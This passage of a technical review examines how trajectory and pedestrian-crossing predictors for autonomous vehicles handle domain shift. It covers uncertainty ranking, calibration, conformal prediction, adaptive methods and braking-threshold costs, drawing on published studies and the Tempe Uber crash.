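Shao and colleagues report that this score rose when an unfamiliar intersection raised the error, which supports the claim that uncertainty rises under a real domain shift.

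Unfamiliarity may not explain the whole increase. In the in-domain tests at Tianjin, the score was strongly related to speed and acceleration, and some of the other intersections have faster traffic. If every distance doubled, the networks' predictions would lie twice as far apart and the entropy would rise by ln 4, or about 1.4, even if the scene were just as familiar. The six-by-six design allows a fairer comparison, in which a local ensemble and one trained elsewhere are tested on the same data.

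The score was also high for vehicles about to enter the Tianjin intersection, when they could still go several ways. Shao and colleagues call the score epistemic uncertainty, but here it seems to reflect the ambiguity of the vehicle's future path more than the model's unfamiliarity with the situation.

In *Stochasticity in Motion*, Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2024) tried to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. They take the entropy of the ensemble's averaged prediction as the total uncertainty and the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions as the aleatoric part. The difference is the epistemic part.

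Suppose two networks predict whether a car will turn left or right at a T-junction. If both give each direction a probability of 0.5, the total entropy and the average entropy are both 0.69, so the epistemic part is zero. If one network is certain of left and the other of right, their averaged prediction is still 50:50, so the total entropy is still 0.69. The average entropy is now zero because each network is certain, so all of the total is epistemic.

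They applied this to vehicles in nuScenes, a dataset from Boston and Singapore, but created the shifts artificially by reversing or shuffling the target vehicle's past positions, blanking half of every vehicle's history, or deleting three quarters of the lanes from the map. For an ensemble of three different network designs, the median epistemic uncertainty on the altered data was usually above the upper quartile for normal data, but with blanked histories it exceeded only the normal median. Aleatoric uncertainty also rose, which is reasonable because more futures are plausible when the predictor has less information.

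These alterations resemble sensor faults more than a move to a new city. A car with a shuffled history appears to jump back and forth, which is unusually easy for a network to detect. Data from real streets in another country may resemble the training data even though people there behave differently.

### Whether uncertainty still ranks the errors

*Reliable Multimodal Trajectory Prediction via Error Aligned Uncertainty Optimization* (Kose, Krishnan and colleagues, 2022) reports results on the Shifts dataset, which has separate in-domain and shifted test data. The scenes come from three seasons, three times of day and four kinds of weather, and the task is to predict vehicles' paths over 5 seconds. Each model samples ten paths and keeps the five to which it assigns the highest likelihood. Its uncertainty is the negative average log-likelihood of those five paths.

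The table shows results for one of the benchmark's two standard models. The error is an average over the five paths, weighted by their probabilities. For the error-detection AUC, a prediction counts as wrong if its error is above 1.6.

| Measure | In-domain | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 1.48 | 1.52 |
| R-AUC | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Correlation between uncertainty and error | 0.48 | 0.53 |
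| Error-detection AUC | 0.76 | 0.82 |

Ranking was slightly better on the shifted data by all three measures of uncertainty. R-AUC was 57% of its random value (half the average error) in-domain and 47% under shift, which also indicates better ranking under shift. Part of this difference could come from how the errors are distributed, because the same quality of ranking removes more error when a few very bad predictions account for most of it.

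The shift was also mild, since the average error rose by only 3%. The result shows that uncertainty can still be used to rank predictions by error under a real change of conditions, but the ranking might not hold at an intersection where the error doubles.

Kose and colleagues then added a term to the training objective that penalises uncertain predictions with low error and certain predictions with high error. For the benchmark's other standard model, this raised the correlation under shift from 0.52 to 0.62. It cut the average error by 5% in-domain but by less than 1% under shift, so the improvement in ranking carried over to the shifted data much more than the improvement in accuracy. They describe the resulting models as well calibrated, but the new term only rewards predictions for falling on the right side of two thresholds and doesn't compare stated probabilities with observed frequencies.

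Distelzweig and colleagues found the opposite for ranking. On normal nuScenes data, the total uncertainty of their mixed ensemble correlated at 0.38 with the error of the best of five predicted paths. On the altered data, the correlation fell for most of the ensembles they tried and rose for some. Ensembles still did better than single networks in more than half of the comparisons, and the mixed ensemble did better in all of them.

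The two studies may have reached different results because their shifts differed in severity. If nearly every case in the new data is unfamiliar, the uncertainty score may be high for all of them, making it hard to separate the worst predictions from the rest. But the studies also used different models, uncertainty scores and definitions of error, so this evidence isn't enough to establish the cause.

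How the score combines the networks' outputs also affects how well it correlates with the error. For the same mixed ensemble on normal data, an older formula for epistemic uncertainty, based on how much the networks' log-likelihoods vary, had a correlation of 0.06 with the error, while the new epistemic measure reached 0.28.

Shao and colleagues also drew retention curves, but only for a model trained and tested at Tianjin. There, the deep ensemble ranked errors better than Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats a prediction with random parts of one network switched off. Their study therefore supports the claim that uncertainty rises under shift, but provides no evidence on how well uncertainty ranks errors under shift.

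### Calibration in a new city

The lowest published ECE values come from in-domain tests. In *Evidential Uncertainty Estimation for Multi-Modal Trajectory Prediction*, Marvi, Rist and colleagues (2025) used evidential learning, as TrEP does, to estimate the uncertainty of both predicted positions and path probabilities. Their ECE over six path options was 0.01 on Argoverse 2 and 0.00 on Argoverse 1, after rounding. They present the Argoverse 1 result as evidence that the method generalises, but trained a separate model on each dataset. The examples they discuss mostly involve vehicles, and they give no separate results for pedestrians.

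Their experiments show that calibration can improve without ranking improving. On Argoverse 1, a version that used evidential learning only for positions had an ECE of 0.05. Adding it for the path probabilities lowered the ECE to 0.00, but R-AUC, with errors weighted by path probability, barely changed, going from 0.74 to 0.75. On Argoverse 2, the same addition worsened R-AUC from 1.09 to 1.16.

Marvi and colleagues also used uncertainty to choose training data. A model trained on 75% of Argoverse 2, including the cases with the most uncertain predictions, was slightly more accurate than one trained on all of it. But selecting difficult cases changes the mix of situations in the training data, which could distort the predicted probabilities, much as class weights do in crossing predictors. They don't report an ECE for this experiment.

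Manas, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of path probabilities in a new city, in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification*. Their model chooses among 415 fixed paths, after learning from traffic rules which are legal. They trained it in Boston, where traffic drives on the right, and tested it in Singapore, where traffic drives on the left, then swapped the cities. The task is to predict 6 seconds of a vehicle's path from 1 second of history. The table gives averages over five training runs. Rank is the position of the correct path when all 415 are sorted by the probability the model assigns them.

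| Trained in | Tested in | Error of the top path | Log loss | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Singapore | 4.28 m | 3.23 | 12.5 |
| Boston | Singapore | 4.48 m | 3.47 | 16.6 |
| Boston | Boston | 4.27 m | 3.19 | 12.2 |
| Singapore | Boston | 4.97 m | 3.54 | 17.6 |

In Singapore, log loss rose by 0.24 when the training data came from Boston, so the geometric mean probability assigned to the correct path fell from 4.0% to 3.1%. In Boston, it fell from 4.1% to 2.9%.

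Testing in an unfamiliar city hurt performance about as much as removing most of the training data. In another experiment, with both cities in training and testing, halving the training data raised log loss from 3.15 to 3.18, and keeping only a tenth raised it to 3.45. The difference in size between the Boston and Singapore portions (61% and 39% of the scenes) therefore probably explains little of the drop in performance between cities.

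Manas and colleagues use log loss and rank to measure calibration, but neither isolates it. Log loss also depends on how well the model distinguishes the paths, and rank depends only on their order, which temperature scaling would not change. Rank got worse in the new city, so at least part of the problem there was that the model ordered the paths less accurately. A tester could find out how much of the problem was miscalibration by measuring how much a correction improves log loss in the new city, as V-ECE does.

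They report ECE only for the model trained and tested on both cities, where it was 0.02. If they had counted all 415 options equally, the ECE could not have exceeded 2/415, or about 0.005, because the probabilities in each case add up to 1 and only one option is correct. The 0.02 therefore probably covers only the model's top choice, which makes it weak evidence of how well the model estimates the probability of a less likely path, such as one that leads into a pedestrian's way.

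The table shows which of the three properties each study tested on data unlike its training data. It omits the study by Yao and colleagues, which had no uncertainty measure, and the one by Marvi and colleagues, which had no domain shift.

| Study | Road users | Shift | Uncertainty rises | Uncertainty ranks errors | Probabilities stay calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kose and colleagues | Vehicles | Real, mild | Not reported | Yes | Not measured |
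| Shao and colleagues | Vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists | Real, large | Yes | Not reported | Not measured |
| Distelzweig and colleagues | Vehicles | Artificial | Yes | Usually less well | Not measured |
| Manas and colleagues | Vehicles | Real | Not reported | Not reported | Log loss gets worse |

None of the four studies reports coverage or ECE on shifted data. A developer could use them to justify treating high uncertainty as a warning, but not trusting a predicted probability of 5% in a new city.

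### Pedestrians and the width of the region

Pedestrian trajectory studies are much smaller. *Uncertainty estimation of pedestrian future trajectory using Bayesian approximation* (Nayak, Eskandarian and Doerzaph, 2022) applied Monte Carlo dropout to three kinds of network, mainly on the ETH dataset, which has about 420 pedestrian paths. The networks take 3.2 seconds of a person's path as input and predict the next 4.8 seconds. Repeating the prediction gives a set of paths, whose average is the forecast and whose variance is the uncertainty estimate.

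Nayak and colleagues say that the true path mostly lies within the 95% interval. "Mostly" is too vague for a planner, and there is reason to expect such intervals to be too narrow, because the variance between repeated predictions reflects only epistemic uncertainty, which they set out to measure, and not the variation in what people do. A network with enough data could make nearly the same prediction every time, even for a pedestrian who is equally likely to turn left or right.

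Suppose the repeated predictions have a standard deviation of 0.3 metres in each direction, and the pedestrian's own behaviour adds independent variation with a standard deviation of 0.4 metres. The total standard deviation is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 metres in each direction. A 95% region based only on the repeated predictions would contain the person 66% of the time, even in a familiar place. A region based only on the disagreement between networks in a deep ensemble would have the same problem.

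The test data may also have been too similar to the training data. To get more training examples, Nayak and colleagues cut each path into overlapping sequences of 20 time steps, each starting one step after the last, so a path of 29 steps yields ten sequences. They used 1,260 of the resulting 1,597 sequences for training and 337 for testing. If they divided the sequences at random, parts of the same person's walk would appear in both sets, and the measured errors would be smaller than for new people.

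ETH and the related UCY dataset together contain five scenes, which allows a stricter test that leaves out one scene at a time. Two scenes, ZARA1 and ZARA2, appear from their names to show the same place, so a tester should leave them out together.

Even these small datasets could reveal a serious loss of coverage, such as a 90% region that contained only 56% of the pedestrians. The standard error of a measured coverage of 90% is about 1.5 percentage points with 420 independent paths, and about 3 points with 90 people in a held-out scene.

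## What miscalibration costs a planner

A miscalibrated probability does harm only if it changes what the vehicle does. A planner that brakes at a crossing probability of 0.60 would also brake at 0.90, so an error of 30 percentage points doesn't change its decision. But an error of a few points can lead to the wrong decision near the probability at which braking becomes worthwhile.

### The braking threshold

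Suppose a planner can either brake or drive on. Braking for someone who then stays on the kerb costs b, which includes the delay and the risk that a following car hits the vehicle from behind. Driving on when the person steps out costs m. For simplicity, the right decision costs nothing. If p is the true probability of crossing, braking costs (1 − p)b on average and driving on costs pm, so braking is cheaper when

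p > b / (b + m)

If failing to yield is 19 times as bad as braking needlessly, m = 19b and the threshold is 1/20, or 0.05.

Suppose a predictor gives a group of pedestrians a crossing probability of 0.02, but 10% of them cross. The planner drives on, which costs 0.10 × 19b = 1.9b per pedestrian. Braking would have cost 0.9b.

The wrong decision costs (b + m) × |p − threshold| more than the right one. The table shows this difference for four groups of pedestrians, with m = 19b.

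| Predicted probability | Share who cross | Decision | Cost of driving on | Cost of braking | Avoidable cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | Drive on | 0.38b | 0.98b | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.10 | Drive on | 1.9b | 0.9b | 1.0b |
| 0.12 | 0.02 | Brake | 0.38b | 0.98b | 0.6b |
| 0.60 | 0.90 | Brake | 17.1b | 0.1b | 0 |

A tester should therefore report calibration close to the threshold, especially as an average ECE can hide large relative errors at low probabilities.

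The rule is even simpler in terms of odds, because the threshold becomes b/m. If a predictor multiplies the true odds of crossing by some number, the planner acts as though failing to yield were that many times as bad. Class weights fitted to PIE's crossing share multiply the odds by 2.6 in the ideal case. A planner with a probability threshold of 0.05 would then start braking for people whose true probability of crossing is about 0.02. The size of this extra caution, which some developers might welcome, depends on how many people happened to cross in that one dataset.

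The ratio of 19 is only an illustration. Failing to yield doesn't always cause a collision, since the pedestrian may step back or the car may still stop, so m is an average over near misses and deaths. If m were 999b, the threshold would be 0.001. To measure a crossing rate of 0.001 with a standard error of 0.0005, a tester would need about 4,000 independent pedestrians who received predictions near 0.001.

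### Needless stops

Overestimating the probability of crossing is also harmful. If a planner brakes for 1,000 people of whom 2% cross, it avoids 20 failures to yield but brakes needlessly 980 times. With m = 19b, the total loss is 980b, compared with 380b for driving on.

The harm from a needless stop, b, is greater when another car is close behind, because its driver may not expect the car ahead to brake for someone who is standing still. If b doubles and m stays the same, the threshold rises from 0.05 to 2/21, or about 0.095. Real planners also have more than two options. They can ease off the accelerator early, which does little harm and gives the predictor more video before the planner has to decide whether to brake hard.

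If the predicted uncertainty is too high, a robot in a crowd can stop completely, because the regions people might occupy become so large that the planner finds no acceptable path between them. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022) call this the robot freezing problem in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*.

### Simulated robots in recorded crowds

The most direct evidence that better calibration improves planning comes from Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026), in *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*. They took four networks that predict a pedestrian's position as a two-dimensional normal distribution and trained each one twice, once with the usual log loss and once with a new loss designed for calibration. They then placed a simulated robot in 268 scenarios with recorded crowds from the ETH and UCY datasets. The robot used model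 predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short path, carries out the first step and plans again.

The table combines their collision rates for four scenes, weighted by the number of scenarios.

| Predictor | Collisions, usual loss | Collisions, calibration loss |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla LSTM | 15% | 10% |
| Social-LSTM | 12% | 12% |
| Social-STGCNN | 20% | 16% |
| DSTIGCN | 15% | 14% |

Looking at each predictor in each scene separately gives 16 comparisons. With the new loss, the robot reached its goal more often in ten, less often in five, and equally often in one. The size of the calibration improvement seems to matter. In the eight comparisons where the calibration error fell by at least 0.05, success rose in seven and stayed the same in one. In the seven where the error fell by less, success rose in three and fell in four. In the remaining comparison, both calibration and success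 got worse.

This pattern supports the claim that calibration helps, but the 268 scenarios come from only 67 stretches of recorded pedestrian movement, each used four times with different start and goal positions. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues also tuned the training settings for the new loss but kept the originally published settings for the old one.

Extra caution may also explain some of the new loss's benefit. For DSTIGCN on the ETH scene, the new loss raised the success rate from 80% to 91%, but the average position error rose from 1.14 to 3.25 metres and the robot took about twice as long to reach its goal. A fairer test would adjust both planners until they took equally long and then compare collisions.

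The planner's published settings raise another question. It limits the estimated probability of a collision with each pedestrian to 0.2 and also keeps the robot at least 0.8 metres from each predicted position. For a circular normal distribution with standard deviation s, the probability limit requires a distance of

s × √(−2 ln(2.5 s²))

The distance required by the probability limit never exceeds 0.54 metres, so the fixed distance is always stricter. Above a standard deviation of about 0.63 metres, the probability limit allows the robot to go anywhere, because the distribution is too spread out for any spot to exceed the limit. This calculation is original to the report. It suggests that calibration affected the robot mainly through another part of the planner, which penalises closeness relative to the predicted spread, or through elongated distributions. It also shows that a more uncertain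 forecast does not always make a planner more careful.

Zhang and Alanwar (2026), in *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty*, tested two predictors on 39,829 vehicle trajectories from nuScenes, each with a stationary obstacle. They set the warning level so that about 10% of safe cases triggered a false alarm. When they assessed risk over whole six-second trajectories, their own predictor led to collisions in 6.7% of cases, compared with 9.7% for a standard mixture of normal distributions. When they assessed each moment separately, the standard mixture did better, at 6.3% compared with 8.0%. The better predictor can therefore depend on whether the planner assesses risk over a whole path or one moment at a time.

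Some planners estimate a probability by drawing random sample paths from the predictor, which adds another source of error. In a test by Zhang and Alanwar on 5,000 scenarios, a planner that drew only two samples changed its decision between repetitions in 33% of cases. With 100 samples, it did so in 0.9% of all cases and 2.7% of ambiguous ones. If the true probability is 0.05, an estimate from 100 samples has a standard error of 0.022, so a planner can brake inconsistently when the probability is near its braking threshold, even if the predictor is perfectly calibrated.

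Both studies mostly tested planning on familiar data. In one exception, Zhang and Alanwar trained their predictor on nuScenes and tested its collision warnings on another driving dataset, nuPlan. The warnings had an AUC of 0.519, barely better than chance, even though both datasets include Boston and Singapore.

### Training for calibration

One way to give the planner better probabilities is to change how the predictor learns. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues start from a property of the two-dimensional normal distribution. If D² is the squared Mahalanobis distance between the predicted and actual positions, a correct forecast satisfies

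P(D² ≤ x) = 1 − e^(−x/2)

The region within one standard deviation should contain the person 39% of the time, the region within two 86%, and the region within three 99%. The loss penalises the average difference between the curve of these expected percentages and the curve the network produces. A separate term penalises errors in the predicted position.

Some researchers argue that log loss tends to produce distributions that are too narrow or too wide. Ivanovic, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting*, make a similar argument and warn that an overconfident forecast can lead a vehicle to treat occupied space as free. Although log loss on a single recorded path is lowest for an extremely narrow distribution around the true position, log loss is a proper score, so on average it is lowest for the true distribution. The overconfidence therefore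 probably comes from networks fitting limited training data too closely.

The new loss works best when the pedestrians encountered in deployment resemble those in the training data. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues also trained DSTIGCN on three scenes and tested it on the fourth. This test provides the evidence on coverage under domain shift that the vehicle studies lacked. The table shows the gap between stated and actual coverage, averaged across 100 regions of different sizes and all four scenes.

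| Training loss | Trained on the test scene | Test scene left out |
|---|---|---|
| Usual log loss | 0.109 | 0.196 |
| Calibration loss | 0.056 | 0.152 |

The network trained with the calibration loss was still better calibrated than the ordinary network on average, although it did worse on one of the four unfamiliar scenes. But its calibration error nearly tripled, exceeding that of the ordinary network on familiar scenes. Its average position error fell from 1.11 to 0.66 metres, probably because the networks had overfitted the small ETH scene when they trained on it alone. A developer who checked only accuracy would have concluded that the network worked better in unfamiliar places. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues did not run the planner with these unfamiliar scenes.

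### Conformal regions

Conformal prediction leaves the predictor unchanged and builds regions from its past errors. The developer runs the predictor on a calibration set of k recorded paths and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. The error at rank (k + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up to a whole number, is the radius of the region around the predicted position needed to cover a new pedestrian with probability 1 − δ. With 99 paths and δ = 0.1, this is the 90th smallest error.

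The guarantee holds for any predictor, though a poor one gets larger regions. It requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution.

Lindemann and colleagues put such regions into a planner and tested it at a simulated CARLA intersection with four pedestrians. They wanted the car to keep its distance throughout a run with at least 95% probability. To cover 30 time steps, they divided the allowed failure probability of 0.05 by 30. With 1,500 calibration paths, the formula then gives the second-largest error. The car broke the distance rule in 1 of 100 runs, within the 5% limit. In another simulation, all predicted positions fell inside their regions in 498 of 500 test cases, although the guarantee required only 95%, so the regions were larger than necessary.

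In these simulations, the calibration and test pedestrians came from the same distribution. Lindemann and colleagues also assume that the car doesn't affect how people walk, and they acknowledge that a robot coming too close could violate this assumption. If the prediction errors were normally distributed and were 50% larger in a new city, a 90% region from the old city would contain only 64% of people in the new one.

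One proposed remedy is a more robust version of conformal prediction that covers every distribution within a chosen statistical distance of the calibration data. The developer would have to know how different the new city is, and allowing for a larger difference makes the prediction regions larger. In practice, coverage doesn't always fall under domain shift. Zhang and Alanwar aimed for 90% and averaged 90.9% when they left out one ETH or UCY scene at a time. In a nuScenes test that separated vehicles by speed, coverage on the unfamiliar group rose to 99.8%, which suggests the regions were too large.

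For a yes-or-no crossing prediction, the conformal set contains "will cross", "will not cross" or both, and a planner can brake whenever the set includes "will cross". The usual guarantee is inadequate for this because it only limits the average error rate over all pedestrians. If only 3% of people cross, a set that always contains just "will not cross" is correct 97% of the time but misses every person who crosses.

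A better method is to calibrate on crossers alone. The developer sorts the predicted crossing probabilities of the people who crossed and chooses a braking threshold that about 95% of them exceed. The 95% guarantee holds under label shift, but not if the way crossers look or behave changes.

Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues object that conformal prediction needs enough data for separate training, calibration and test sets, which pedestrian datasets often can't provide. They also argue that correcting a forecast afterwards doesn't improve the quality of its prediction regions, so it is better to train the predictor to produce good ones.

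The amount of calibration data needed depends on the guarantee. A 95% region for one time step requires only 19 calibration paths. The 30-step guarantee in the CARLA test requires at least 599, and with fewer the region would be infinitely large. A small pedestrian dataset may not have 599 paths left over after training and testing.

The second objection holds for plain circles of equal size, which are no larger for a child chasing a ball than for a person walking steadily. But a developer can divide each error by the predicted spread before sorting, as Zhang and Alanwar do. The predicted spread then determines which pedestrians get larger regions, and the calibration data set the overall scale. Training for calibration can therefore be combined with conformal prediction. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues didn't test a conformal method, so their experiments don't show which works better in a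 planner.

### Regions that adapt

Adaptive conformal prediction adjusts the regions as new errors come in. Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, use the rule

δ(t+1) = δ(t) + γ(δ − e(t))

Here δ is the target failure rate, δ(t) is the value currently used to choose the region, and γ sets the size of the adjustments. The error e(t) is 1 if the last position fell outside its region (a miss) and 0 if it fell inside (a hit). With δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers δ(t) by 0.045, which makes the next region larger. A hit raises δ(t) by 0.005, so it takes nine hits to cancel out one miss.

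This rule does not require a separate calibration set or any similarity between the new city and the old one. It suits changes that last long enough for it to learn from them, such as pedestrians consistently walking faster than predicted.

The guarantee covers only the average over time. If δ(t) starts at 0.1, the average coverage after T updates is at least

0.9 − 0.15 / (0.05 T)

The guaranteed average hit rate is 0.897 after 1,000 updates but only 0.60 after 10, which take five seconds at the CARLA planner's two updates per second. An encounter at a kerb may be over by then. A predictor can also meet this average with many hits on an empty pavement followed by several misses when someone steps out.

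The planner can't check a two-second forecast until two seconds later, when the pedestrian may already be in the road. Dixit and colleagues prove their coverage result only for predictions one step ahead, and they use longer-range prediction regions without a guarantee.

*Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* uses the same kind of region in a different type of planner, as a shield that rules out unsafe actions.

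### Doubting the human model

A vehicle can also watch how well its model explains the person in front of it. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, model a walking person as choosing each movement u with a probability proportional to

e^(βQ(u))

where Q is higher for movements that lead more directly to a known goal. If β is large, the model predicts an almost straight walk to the goal. If β is near zero, all movements are about equally likely. Other researchers usually interpret β as how rational the person is, but Fisac and colleagues use it as a measure of how far to trust the model, and update it with Bayes' rule after every movement.

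Suppose the vehicle starts with a 90% belief in a high β and 10% in a low one. The person then steps sideways, which has a probability of 0.01 under the high value and 0.20 under the low one. The belief in the high value falls to 31% after this step and to 2% after another like it. The predicted positions spread out within a few observations, without any labels from the new place.

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them around a simulated quadcopter. They compared the adaptive method with a fixed high β and a fixed low one. When people walked straight to a known goal, all three did about equally well. When people walked around a coffee spill that was missing from the robot's map, the adaptive version nearly always kept a safe distance and reached its goal faster, while both fixed versions came closer to the person. When people headed for an unknown goal, all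 three kept similar distances, but the adaptive version was several seconds faster.

The low-confidence robot's result is surprising because one would expect it to be the most cautious. A possible reason is that its forecast was spread so thinly that the collision probability at positions near the person fell below the planner's 1% limit, as can happen with the probability limit in the 2026 planner.

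The method works best when people's movements reveal the model's error. Someone standing at a kerb gives little evidence of this kind. If pedestrians in a new city tend to step out in front of moving cars, they may look like any other waiting pedestrians until they step out.

Fisac and colleagues tested with only one person at a time and assumed that people don't react to the robot. They also estimated the collision risk of a path by its riskiest single moment, which they acknowledge tends to underestimate the risk. If a path had ten moments, each with an independent 1% risk, the total risk would be 9.6%, but their estimate would be 1%. They argue that constant replanning reduces the danger, because the robot can change course when the estimated risk rises.

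### Calibrating the decision

A planner's purpose is to avoid bad outcomes, and it can adjust its decisions for this directly. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, use a number λ that makes a planner more or less aggressive, and update it after each decision:

λ(t+1) = λ(t) + η(ε − loss(t))

The loss lies between 0 and 1, ε is the average loss the developer will accept, and η sets the speed of adjustment.

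For a crossing predictor, λ could be the braking threshold, with a loss of 1 whenever the car fails to yield. Suppose ε = 0.01, η = 0.02 and the threshold starts at 0.05. One failure lowers the threshold to about 0.03, and it takes 99 encounters without a failure to bring it back. If the threshold falls below zero, the car brakes for everyone. Provided that it can then always yield in time, their theorem limits the share of failures after t encounters to

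0.01 + 3.5 / t

The limit is 13 failures in 1,000 encounters. It holds in any city and for any predictor, because it doesn't depend on how the data arise. The method also ignores uncertainty that doesn't affect the decision, such as which way a pedestrian behind the car will turn.

Lekeufack and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated robot moving among pedestrians from the Stanford Drone Dataset. The planner adjusted how strongly it avoided predicted positions, and the robot reached its goal faster than one using adaptive conformal regions. It avoided collisions when η, which sets the speed of adjustment, was large enough, but when η was close to zero it adapted too slowly and hit pedestrians.

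The guarantee has a serious drawback on real streets because the car learns from its failures. A developer could reduce the danger by counting near misses as losses, as long as near misses predict collisions and happen often enough to learn from. In the robot test, the loss was based on the distance to the nearest person, with a target average of at least two metres. The average can meet that target even when there is a collision, since 19 moments at 2.2 metres and one at zero average 2.09 metres.

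The limit also doesn't restrict needless braking, so a car with a useless predictor could meet it by stopping for almost everyone. If a manufacturer shared one threshold across its fleet, the fleet could meet the limit on average while often failing to yield in a new city. Suppose 98% of encounters take place in familiar cities, where the car fails to yield in 0.4% of them, and 2% in a new city, where it fails in 30%. The overall rate is 0.99%, just under the 1% limit.

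### The Tempe crash

In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the automated system had detected her but kept changing how it classified her. With each change, the system discarded her earlier tracking history, so it could not use her steady movement across the road to predict her path. The system was also not designed to account for jaywalking pedestrians.

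The case shows how unfamiliar behaviour can cause a failure before the system computes a crossing probability. If a predictor's possible outcomes don't include crossing the road away from a crosswalk, that outcome effectively has a probability of zero. The label-shift correction can't fix this, because it multiplies the odds and zero odds stay at zero. A method like that of Fisac and colleagues could in principle detect that the pedestrian isn't moving as predicted, but it needs a continuous record of her movements. The benchmark crossing predictors, which need 16 consecutive frames of the same person, would also do worse if the tracker kept restarting.

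A single crash can't show whether a predictor is well calibrated, because measuring calibration requires the outcomes of many cases with similar predicted probabilities. When a well-calibrated predictor gives pedestrians a 2% chance of crossing, about one in fifty will cross. Investigators also select cases because something went wrong, so a collection of crash reports would make almost any predictor look overconfident that pedestrians would wait.

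Driving logs are more suitable if they record the predicted probability, what the car did and whether the pedestrian crossed. But people may cross because the car slowed down for them. An operator can partly avoid this problem by looking at predictions below the braking threshold, where the car drove on.

A first check of a hundred independent encounters in the new city would usually let an operator detect the error in the braking example. Suppose the log contains 100 different people who each received a crossing probability of 0.02. If the predictor is right, seven or more of them will cross in about one such sample in 240. If the true rate is 10%, seven or more will cross in about 88% of samples. At that rate, however, the car would have failed to yield to about ten people during those encounters.
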